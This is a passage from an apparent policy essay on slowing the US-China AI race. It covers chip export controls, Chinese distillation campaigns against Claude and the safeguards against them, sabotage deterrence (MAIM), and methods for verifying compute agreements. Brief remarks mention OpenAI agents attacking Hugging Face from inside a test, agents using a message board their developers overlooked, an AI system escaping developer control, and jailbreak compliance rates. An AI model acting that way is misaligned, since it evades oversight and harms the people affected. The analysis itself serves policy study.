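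Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would have to make up the shortfall. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Its share could fall even as its output rises, because Nvidia is growing too. The memory controls seem to be part of the reason Huawei lags. Only about 16 per cent of its AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes. If Chinese factories learn to make the memory in quantity, the controls will stop slowing Huawei in this way.

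Critics of the controls note that Chinese models stayed within months of American ones on benchmarks through four years of restrictions. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, renting and distillation, which bypass controls that otherwise work. That may well be true, but it is hard to test while those channels are open, because the argument fits a narrow gap as easily as a wide one. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that a better benchmark is how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on Chinese chips. Triolo calls 2027 the critical year for finding out.

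### How copying saves compute

A developer first pre-trains a model, which uses a great deal of compute, and then post-trains it to reason, write code and carry out tasks. Much of the post-training is reinforcement learning, in which many of the model's attempts fail, and developers also test methods that don't work before finding ones that do. A follower that trains its own model on a stronger model's answers benefits from the successes without repeating the failures. The most useful answers include the stronger model's reasoning, the step-by-step working before its reply, because the follower's model can learn the procedure as well as the result.

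Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as an efficient way to transfer capability from a large, expensive "teacher" model to a smaller "student". American developers routinely distil their own models. Toner (2026), in Senate testimony, adds that academics distil commercial models for research, and that most people consider this legitimate unless the aim is to build a competitor. A company trying to stop rivals from distilling its models therefore has to judge who is sending the queries and why, because the queries themselves may be ordinary.

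Distillation helps much less with pre-training. Chan therefore expects safeguards against distillation to affect Chinese developers sooner, by slowing updates between major versions, while limits on compute affect the flagship models that need a large pre-training run. Anthropic argues that the two measures also support each other, because large-scale distillation requires many chips.

Anthropic published its first figures in February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. In June the company told two senators that it had traced another 28.8 million to people linked to Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gave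 much higher numbers.

| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
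| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | |

Interconnects judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February account would have a negligible effect on its next model. The September figure is about 80 times as large and covers only two weeks, so that judgement is of little use now. Still, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of capability gained. Some of the traffic was requests from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's own customers, which the companies passed to Claude without telling the customers. Anthropic also says that distillation gave significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

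On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They also dispute DeepSeek's claim that it trained a model for $5.6 million, because the figure leaves out the value of the data it took, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

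NDTV reports that China called the claims groundless, accused Washington of a double standard and promised to retaliate against further action. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. Some of the gains could have come from those changes even if Anthropic's counts are right.

### What the safeguards have done

Anthropic now shows Claude customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. It also looks for usage patterns typical of copying campaigns, blocks requests it attributes to them, asks suspicious customers to prove their identity and bans accounts. On 12 October it announced that these measures had cut the reasoning data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports a false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. According to ChinaTalk,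 OpenAI reported that the success rate of its own simulated attacks at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

The companies reported both results themselves, and Anthropic can only count the harvesting it detects. Better evidence comes from the Chinese side. A person familiar with Zhipu told Reuters that more effective safeguards had helped delay its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November. Another person said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot.

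The same source said that Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases were now good enough to learn from. Anthropic saw Zhipu make a similar move, giving up on Anthropic's best public model, Fable, for an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because their safeguards were weaker. A Chinese developer can learn from whichever strong American model has the weakest protection, so safeguards at one company achieve much less than the same safeguards at every company. The White House promised in April to share intelligence about the campaigns with American laboratories, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. But the companies compete for customers, and blocking traffic costs money. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against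 Claude* reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue.

No safeguard will stop all copying. A company can hide its model's reasoning, but it has to deliver the code that customers pay for, and anyone who has the code can run it to see whether it works. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers seem to have copied most in programming, where they are also closest to the United States. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

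Followers also use the leader's models as research assistants, which speeds up work that otherwise looks like their own. Alibaba, for example, used Claude to help build its training infrastructure. Anthropic had already acted against this kind of use in June, when it made its newest models less effective at tasks such as designing the systems that pre-train frontier models (Willison 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). The limit depends on the request, so it applies to customers of any nationality.

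### Holding models back

Nobody can distil a model they cannot use. Anthropic says that every distillation campaign it found targeted models on general sale, and that it has seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected users. A leader could similarly keep each new model from the public for some months.

Gan's simple formula shows what this could achieve if the follower copies only from public models. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the follower is six months behind and copies about 80 per cent of its progress, and that the leader starts releasing every new model six months late while still building at full speed. For the first six months the follower has nothing new to learn from, so it slows down just as it would if the leader had stopped. When the first delayed model comes out, the true gap has grown from six months to nearly eight. A year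 later it is about eleven, and it eventually settles at twelve, the old gap plus the delay.

During the first six months, American companies would put no newer model on sale, and Chinese models would come to within two months of the newest American one available. Most trackers of the race compare public models, so the policy would appear to be failing badly just as it was starting to work. Officials who already suspect that China is about to win would face pressure to abandon the policy.

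The calculation also assumes that all copying goes through public models. If half of it goes through other channels, the delay adds three months instead of six. ChinaTalk lists several, including published research, ideas passed on at parties, and spying. One company's delay accomplishes little if another American company releases a comparable model, as Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta suggests. A company that waited would lose sales to one that did not, so the law would probably have to require the delay.

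Delaying a model's public release also deprives defenders of its help. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. Anthropic gives selected partners early access, which keeps part of that benefit while denying the model to most copiers. A delay does nothing about dangers inside the laboratory, so it can help restraint only by widening the lead that a later slowdown would use up.

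### Stolen weights

The longer a company keeps its best model to itself, the more there is to steal. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them has the model. A follower that steals the weights gets the original without any training and without the limits that the developer imposes on customers, whereas distillation takes months of work and produces an imitation. In Gan's terms, a theft immediately reduces the gap to zero, however long the leader took to build it up.

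A Chinese company that stole a model would still need chips to run it, so chip controls would limit how many copies it could run. The theft would do the most harm to a leader that had already slowed down, because it would be relying on a lead of several months that no longer existed. If the leader didn't detect the theft, it would not know to speed up again. The leader therefore has to secure its models before it pauses. Security is also the least provocative way to limit a rival, since Beijing has little basis to object to a company protecting its own models.

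The government does little through export law to protect model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, but BIS removed that control when it formally withdrew the rule in November 2026. A licence requirement would not have stopped theft. The 2026 accusations against Chinese developers mostly concern their use of models as customers under false names. Protecting weights is a separate task that falls mainly to the companies, and Anthropic said it would use part of its six-week delay to do this.

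### What denial provokes

China began building its own chip industry before the American controls. Anthropic's paper points out that Beijing's big investment programmes started years before 2022 and that Chinese companies remain far behind. The controls have nevertheless given Chinese AI developers a reason to use domestic chips that are worse than Nvidia's. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, and Zhipu has been working with Huawei too. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, while China becomes less vulnerable to American restrictions later on. If that is right, the controls work best early and can lose their effect. A leader that imposed them and then spent years developing at full speed could find them weaker when it wanted to slow down.

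China can also retaliate by restricting its own exports. It dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in missiles, drones and many other products, and the 2025 trade truce depends on China continuing to sell them. According to NDTV, this leverage made President Trump retreat from three-digit tariffs and blocked a rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under American sanctions. BIS's actions are consistent with that account. In September 2025 it extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one, then suspended the extension for a year from 10 November, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* reports that BIS has since prolonged the suspension.

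Fear of retaliation may have delayed the chip controls too. Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November the treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have been trying to avoid a "blow up" with China. Yet the administration issued the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping, so concern over rare earths has limited US controls but not stopped them.

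The harm to a later agreement is harder to measure. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai told NDTV that China would like the United States to remove "containment measures", including export controls, if it wants cooperation on AI. After watching Washington tighten the controls for four years, Chinese officials have reason to suspect that a proposed mutual limit is another way to keep China behind. The Global Times made that charge against Amodei's plan.

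Jiang's request also shows that Beijing would make concessions to get the controls lifted. The United States could use them as leverage in negotiations, as Nixon used Safeguard. But the United States could do without Safeguard, whereas lifting chip controls would give China back the compute it must lack for an American slowdown to be safe. Washington could safely make the trade only if it could confirm that China was using the chips within agreed limits.

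### Anthropic's case and Ding's reply

Anthropic's *2028* paper describes two futures. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls, stops distillation and holds a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the other, it does not, and Chinese developers are level with American ones. The paper is largely about which political system will shape the technology, but it also argues that a close race makes AI less safe, because companies feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common technique for defeating safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

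Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. His main objection is about timing. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the paper now gives 2028. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications and logistics, and Ding expects AI to spread slowly too. If AI's effect on national power is ten years away, the controls achieve little now and give China ten years to build an independent chip industry.

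This is a good objection to Anthropic's military argument, that new capabilities could reach the battlefield in weeks, but it is much weaker against the safety argument. An AI system that escapes its developers' control could do harm without first spreading through the economy. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, and Anthropic's models are already speeding up the development of their successors. People who fear that kind of accident think it could happen soon, however slowly factories and armies adopt AI. For them, controls that work for only a few years might be enough, provided the leader slows down during those years.

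Ding also doubts that a large lead makes anyone safer, and quotes a theoretical paper by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors can reduce the danger when capability matters enough. That finding is about the number of teams in a race, not the distance between them. Roussel and colleagues do model distance, and in their model a wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause.

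Ding argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China, especially if checks built into chips turn out to be useful for verifying an agreement. Anthropic thinks a large US lead makes China more likely to engage. The Cold War gives some support to both views. The Soviets rejected a freeze while they were behind, as Ding might have predicted, but they accepted limits on missile defence when the Americans seemed about to build a system the Soviets could not match.

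From the standpoint of restraint, Anthropic's paper is weakest on what happens after the controls succeed. In its good future, the American lead is "growing", and in 2028 American laboratories release models with sudden jumps in ability. The paper argues that a lead would give democracies time to set rules, but it does not propose that anyone develop AI more slowly. Four months later, Amodei proposed slowing development, along with nearly the same measures against China. Because the same controls fit both plans, a government can adopt them without choosing between slowing down and racing.

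In practice, the US has mostly used the controls to compete rather than to slow down. In announcing the November rule, BIS cited national security and the spread of American technology around the world, and did not mention a slower pace. Only companies have paused, briefly and for their own reasons. If the rule cut off every rented chip tomorrow, the 1.3 months gained at IFP's rate would roughly cover Anthropic's six-week delay. A longer slowdown would need a commitment from the US government, such as a statement of how much of any extra lead it would use for safety and when. Without one, any American company could use the months gained to get further ahead.

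## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Chip controls and safeguards against copying slow a rival, but it can continue with whatever it still has. A state that wants to keep a rival from passing a certain point could threaten to sabotage its project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a deterrence system based on that threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

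The proposal starts from the claim that no great power could accept a rival being the only owner of superintelligence. If the rival controlled the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Each state would therefore watch the other's projects, by spying if necessary, and make clear that it could disable any project that looked like a bid for dominance. If such a project went ahead anyway, the state would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to physical attacks and wider hostilities, giving the rival a chance to back down at each step. Both sides would expect this and so hold back.

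Threatening sabotage has two advantages for a state that wants restraint. Export controls slow only the rival, but mutual deterrence slows both sides, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out. A state can also threaten sabotage without building the AI it fears, whereas NATO had to deploy its own missiles in 1983 when the Soviets refused limits on theirs.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

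MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which each side is free to build nuclear weapons and threatens to retaliate if the other uses them. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act against a rival's AI development, so carrying out the threat means striking first. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls this an inversion of Cold War logic. Peace then rested on both sides knowing that a first strike would fail, because enough of the victim's weapons would survive to hit back.

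*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts that logic into a formula. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

*V** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

where *I* is the cost of acting, *D* is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. With *I* = 10 and *D* = 100, the prize must exceed about 22 if π is 0.9, and 1,000 if π is 0.1. Secure arsenals make π small, so neither side has a reason to hurry. In a race to AGI, by contrast, the winner would dominate so completely that the loser could not retaliate. A Lowy Institute essay concludes from the same reasoning that each side would rush out an unfinished, unsafe system to beat the other.

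In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, since nobody could test such an attack in advance and the defender could use decoys, isolated networks and alternative ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, such a state could not be conquered even if it lost the race, so it has much less reason to attack a rival's laboratories.

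In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that MAIM is a form of pre-emption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had objected in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that retaliation would be unreliable and that victims might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because a ruined training run sets the project back no matter who ruined it.

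### Seeing the danger in time

A state that threatens sabotage has to know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest acting against an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation with no people involved. They say that in most projections this process would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to intervene. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replies in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that it might take far less time, and that a state waiting for fully automated research leaves itself almost no margin. A developer could also approach that point in small steps, none of which would justify an attack.

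Events in 2026 support the point about small steps. Anthropic's AI-driven speed-up was gradual, with no particular day on which it crossed a line, and METR could measure it only from inside the company. A foreign intelligence service would need similar access to every leading laboratory. Even that might not be enough, since OpenAI overlooked its own agents' message board for months.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular because a state needs a red line it can monitor before it can make the threat, and it cannot monitor that line without inspections.

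Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. In the worst case, Hendrycks and Khoja add, the rival would learn from an early act of sabotage that it had gone too far. But a rival can avoid crossing the cyberattack line by not attacking. AI companies make progress every working day, so to respect a vague line they would have to stop profitable work without knowing whether they were close to it.

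MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at things outsiders can see, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute. That makes violations easier to spot, but it also forbids much harmless AI, so both countries have to give up far more.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI projects are easy to sabotage. Training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the chip supply chain for months or years.

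Critics expect sabotage to delay a rival's AI project at best. According to MIRI, developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to the last good copy. Mazarr, recalling a critique he published with two RAND colleagues, says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Cutting the power may not do much either. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, note that on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost the grid in two recent events. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the two countries commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

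*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says MAIM also needs laboratory security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. A leader that plans to pause needs stronger security to protect its weights from theft, and that security also keeps out spies and saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* warns that as covert methods fail, only the threat of missiles remains, which would be dangerously unstable.

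Even a credible threat may not deter. In their RAND critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observed that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. If sabotage works with probability *p*, winning is worth *V*, and the only penalty is losing the project, racing beats stopping whenever *p* is below 1. To deter the rival, the threatening state must add a further loss greater than *V*(1 − *p*)/*p*, which is *V* if sabotage works half the time and a ninth of *V* if it works nine times in ten. MIRI also argues that, against stakes as high as world dominance, MAIM would probably have to threaten more than the AI project, which makes it far more dangerous.

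Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat is useful even if the rival races on. It could steer the rival away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend resources on protection. A rival that hardened its sites and refused to talk would also reveal its intentions. These benefits are real, but they amount to slowing the rival, which is less than the mutual halt MAIM is meant to produce.

### Osirak and Stuxnet

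Israel's bombing of Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, gives some evidence of what sabotage achieves. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluded that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, and that a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, told CNN in 2003 that the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Hamza made claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war that proved false, so his figures may be unreliable.

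Iraq gave up on the reactor and turned to enriching uranium at sites that foreign governments largely missed until after the 1991 Gulf War, which ended the programme. The raid's defenders can fairly say that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, but nobody knows how far Iraq would have got with the reactor, which French technicians and international inspectors were watching.

Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. According to a figure MIRI cites, it damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit, or about 1,000 machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency counted about 4,900 centrifuges enriching uranium in mid-2009, under 4,000 for most of the following year, and more than 5,000 by early 2011. Some of the drop may have had other causes. David Sanger reported in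 The New York Times in 2012 that American officials estimated the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back 18 months to two years. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka doubted that Stuxnet had done much, since Iran's enrichment capacity grew over the period.

Neither attack ended a programme, and the one on Iraq probably enlarged it. For AI, a delay might be enough. The follower in the earlier calculations needed seven to nine months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, so a delay of even half the officials' estimate for Iran would double that time. But Osirak shows how an attack could backfire. The attacked government might spend much more, hide the work and lose whatever interest it had in mutual limits. While China is short of chips, it could not multiply its effort as Iraq did, but it could hide more of it.

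The two cases cannot show whether a threat would have worked, because both attackers acted in secret or without warning. They also provide little evidence about escalation, because neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons and Iraq was already at war with Iran in 1981. The United States and China could each do enormous damage in retaliation.

### Would anyone start a war over AI?

Rehman and colleagues feared that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough, with a standing threat to attack and no clear threshold for doing so. A side that thought it could finish before being attacked would have a reason to speed up. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that agreed escalation ladders, talks and inspections would reduce them. That is a good reply if states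 would attack even without the doctrine, but otherwise announcing the doctrine creates the danger it is supposed to manage.

The dispute therefore depends on how likely preventive war is to begin with, and estimates differ widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high extreme and Zachary Burdette's group at RAND at the low one. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that make such a war more or less likely. Another version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies them to three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. If so, a leader's promise not to attack matters at least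 as much as a follower's threat.

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, falls in between. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as described. The same estimates imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is a large risk to take for a one-in-four chance of success.

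The 60 per cent estimate for a Chinese attack looks too high. Karl Mueller of RAND, also writing in the Perry World House collection, suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans get there first, then copy the result and put it to better use. A follower that gets half or more of its progress from the leader would slow itself down by sabotaging the leader. Mazarr adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, with no moment of defeat approaching. Those views could change if AI began improving itself much faster, or if a war broke out over something else. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war, and Delaney notes that attacks on data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun.

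Mazarr's alternative is for both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI, to improve their intelligence about each other, and to make their infrastructure hard to cripple. He also wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind. This is safer than MAIM, but it does not slow either country's AI development.

Threatening sabotage is more plausibly useful after an agreement than before one. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. An agreement would give both sides a limit they had accepted and a way to see whether anyone had broken it, both of which MAIM lacks. Bombing a nuclear power's data centre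 would be no less dangerous under a treaty, but a party that detected a breach could try milder measures first, such as cutting off chips or resuming its own work.

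## Checking a rival's AI development

To tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement to slow down, a state has to find out four things: how many AI chips the rival has, where they are, what they are used for, and whether research continues without them. Under SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count and locate missile silos, and satellites can partly do the same for data centres. Finding out what the chips are used for is harder, because a data centre training a new model looks much like one serving customers. Research may not need many chips, since a small team can find a training method that makes every chip more useful later.

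*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes a system in which each side declares its large data centres and what it did with them. The other side checks that the declarations are true, that the declared work was allowed, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared large data centres. A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest of them. It covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so it would miss small-scale research.

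### What a hidden stock of chips could do

The search for undeclared data centres is likely to be the weakest check, because a small share of the world's chips is enough for a large violation. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ or more calculations, and each hidden chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice. Ten thousand hidden chips could complete a banned run in about 290 days, and 100,000 could do it in about 29 days.

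| Size of the training run (operations) | Time with 10,000 chips | Time with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 290 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four set strict limits on training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A limit weakens as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every nine months, as it once did in image recognition, 10,000 chips that needed 290 days to train a model could train an equally capable one in 18 days three years later.

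Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. A count that was 99.5 per cent complete would miss about 100,000 of them. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the large facilities it has identified hold only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the 4.5 million whose owners are unknown, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

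### Features built into chips

Chips can contain some of the checking equipment. Secure boot, which many chips already have, allows a chip to start only with approved software. Confidential Computing lets several parties run an agreed program on their encrypted data without showing one another the data. With both, a chip could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a given model. Baker and colleagues think no other tool could show as much about what a chip is doing. Confidential Computing could also protect the rival's secrets, because the verifier would receive only the test result.

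The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used Confidential Computing in an early pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But individual researchers with small budgets have broken similar protections on several companies' chips, and a government could spend far more trying to do so. The United States would also have to trust features designed by Huawei, and China would have to trust features designed by Nvidia.

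Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The tool therefore needs the help of the chip's designer, manufacturer and owner, and it is the furthest from being usable against a state.

### Devices attached from outside

A verifier can attach its own equipment to the rival's chips instead of relying on the chips themselves. One kind of device measures the electricity the chips draw, which follows different patterns when they train a model and when they answer users. Software can learn to tell these patterns apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports 95 per cent accuracy in cloud data centres whose operators cooperated, but notes that nobody had shown the method working against an operator that was trying to hide something.

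Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, summarises two tests that other researchers ran in 2026, in which software identified AI training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. Against some disguises that were new to the software, the detection rate fell to 43 per cent in one test and to between 48 and 88 per cent in the other. An extra check in the second test raised the rate back to at least 98 per cent.

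Kimpson tried the opposite method, recording what permitted work looks like and flagging everything else. A sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

These are good results for one chip running one small model. The monitor depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, and with a bad recording it can miss training without any sign that it is failing. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a rate that would produce more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips. A verifier could ignore most of these because a large training run would set off thousands of sensors together, but one false alarm is too few to estimate how often false alarms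 would coincide.

Sensors that measure the electrical current chips draw show when the chips are busy and roughly what kind of work they are doing, but not a model's weights or training data. The operator has to let the verifier attach the sensors, and Baker and colleagues expect that precise accounting could require one per chip, or millions in total.

A second kind of device monitors network traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would turn all the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints from which nobody can practically reconstruct the original, and send the verifier only those. The verifier could later pick some hashes and require the operator to bring the matching data to a secure facility, which would re-run the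 work and report whether it matched what the operator had declared. The operator could read everything the device sends, so neither side would have to trust the other's electronics.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If the operator has misreported a share *p* of its records, then *k* random challenges catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one, however much traffic there was. Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. It could not check data centres that the rival had not declared.

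In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour the cruder approach of restricting how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group with slow outside connections can still run a model that answers users' questions but is of little use in a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the equipment but would not need to see any code.

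### Inspections and chip counts

Inspectors can start work as soon as a rival lets them in. They can visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart think that most other tools need years of development, and that physical access can often substitute for them.

Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft treaty, would keep inspectors on site and switch chips off wherever the checks are not good enough. An inspector can confirm that a chip is off without learning any secrets, but its owner loses all the legitimate work it could have done. Better tools for checking chip use would mainly allow more chips to stay on. IFP similarly argues that without such tools, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing".

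Inspections reveal the location and size of data centres, which gives a state considering sabotage a list of targets. This need not prevent an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Inspectors could also count chips at the factory and follow them to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines. But China is trying to reduce its dependence on this supply chain, and as Huawei makes more chips in Chinese factories, a verifier will need China's permission to count them.

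If inspectors could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. That search would still be difficult, but the rival could not add to its hidden stocks afterwards.

### Location checks

Servers in known places can also roughly locate a chip by timing its replies to their messages. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds of the server's message must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. This method does not show how anyone is using the chip. It also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracted the key could imitate the chip from somewhere else.

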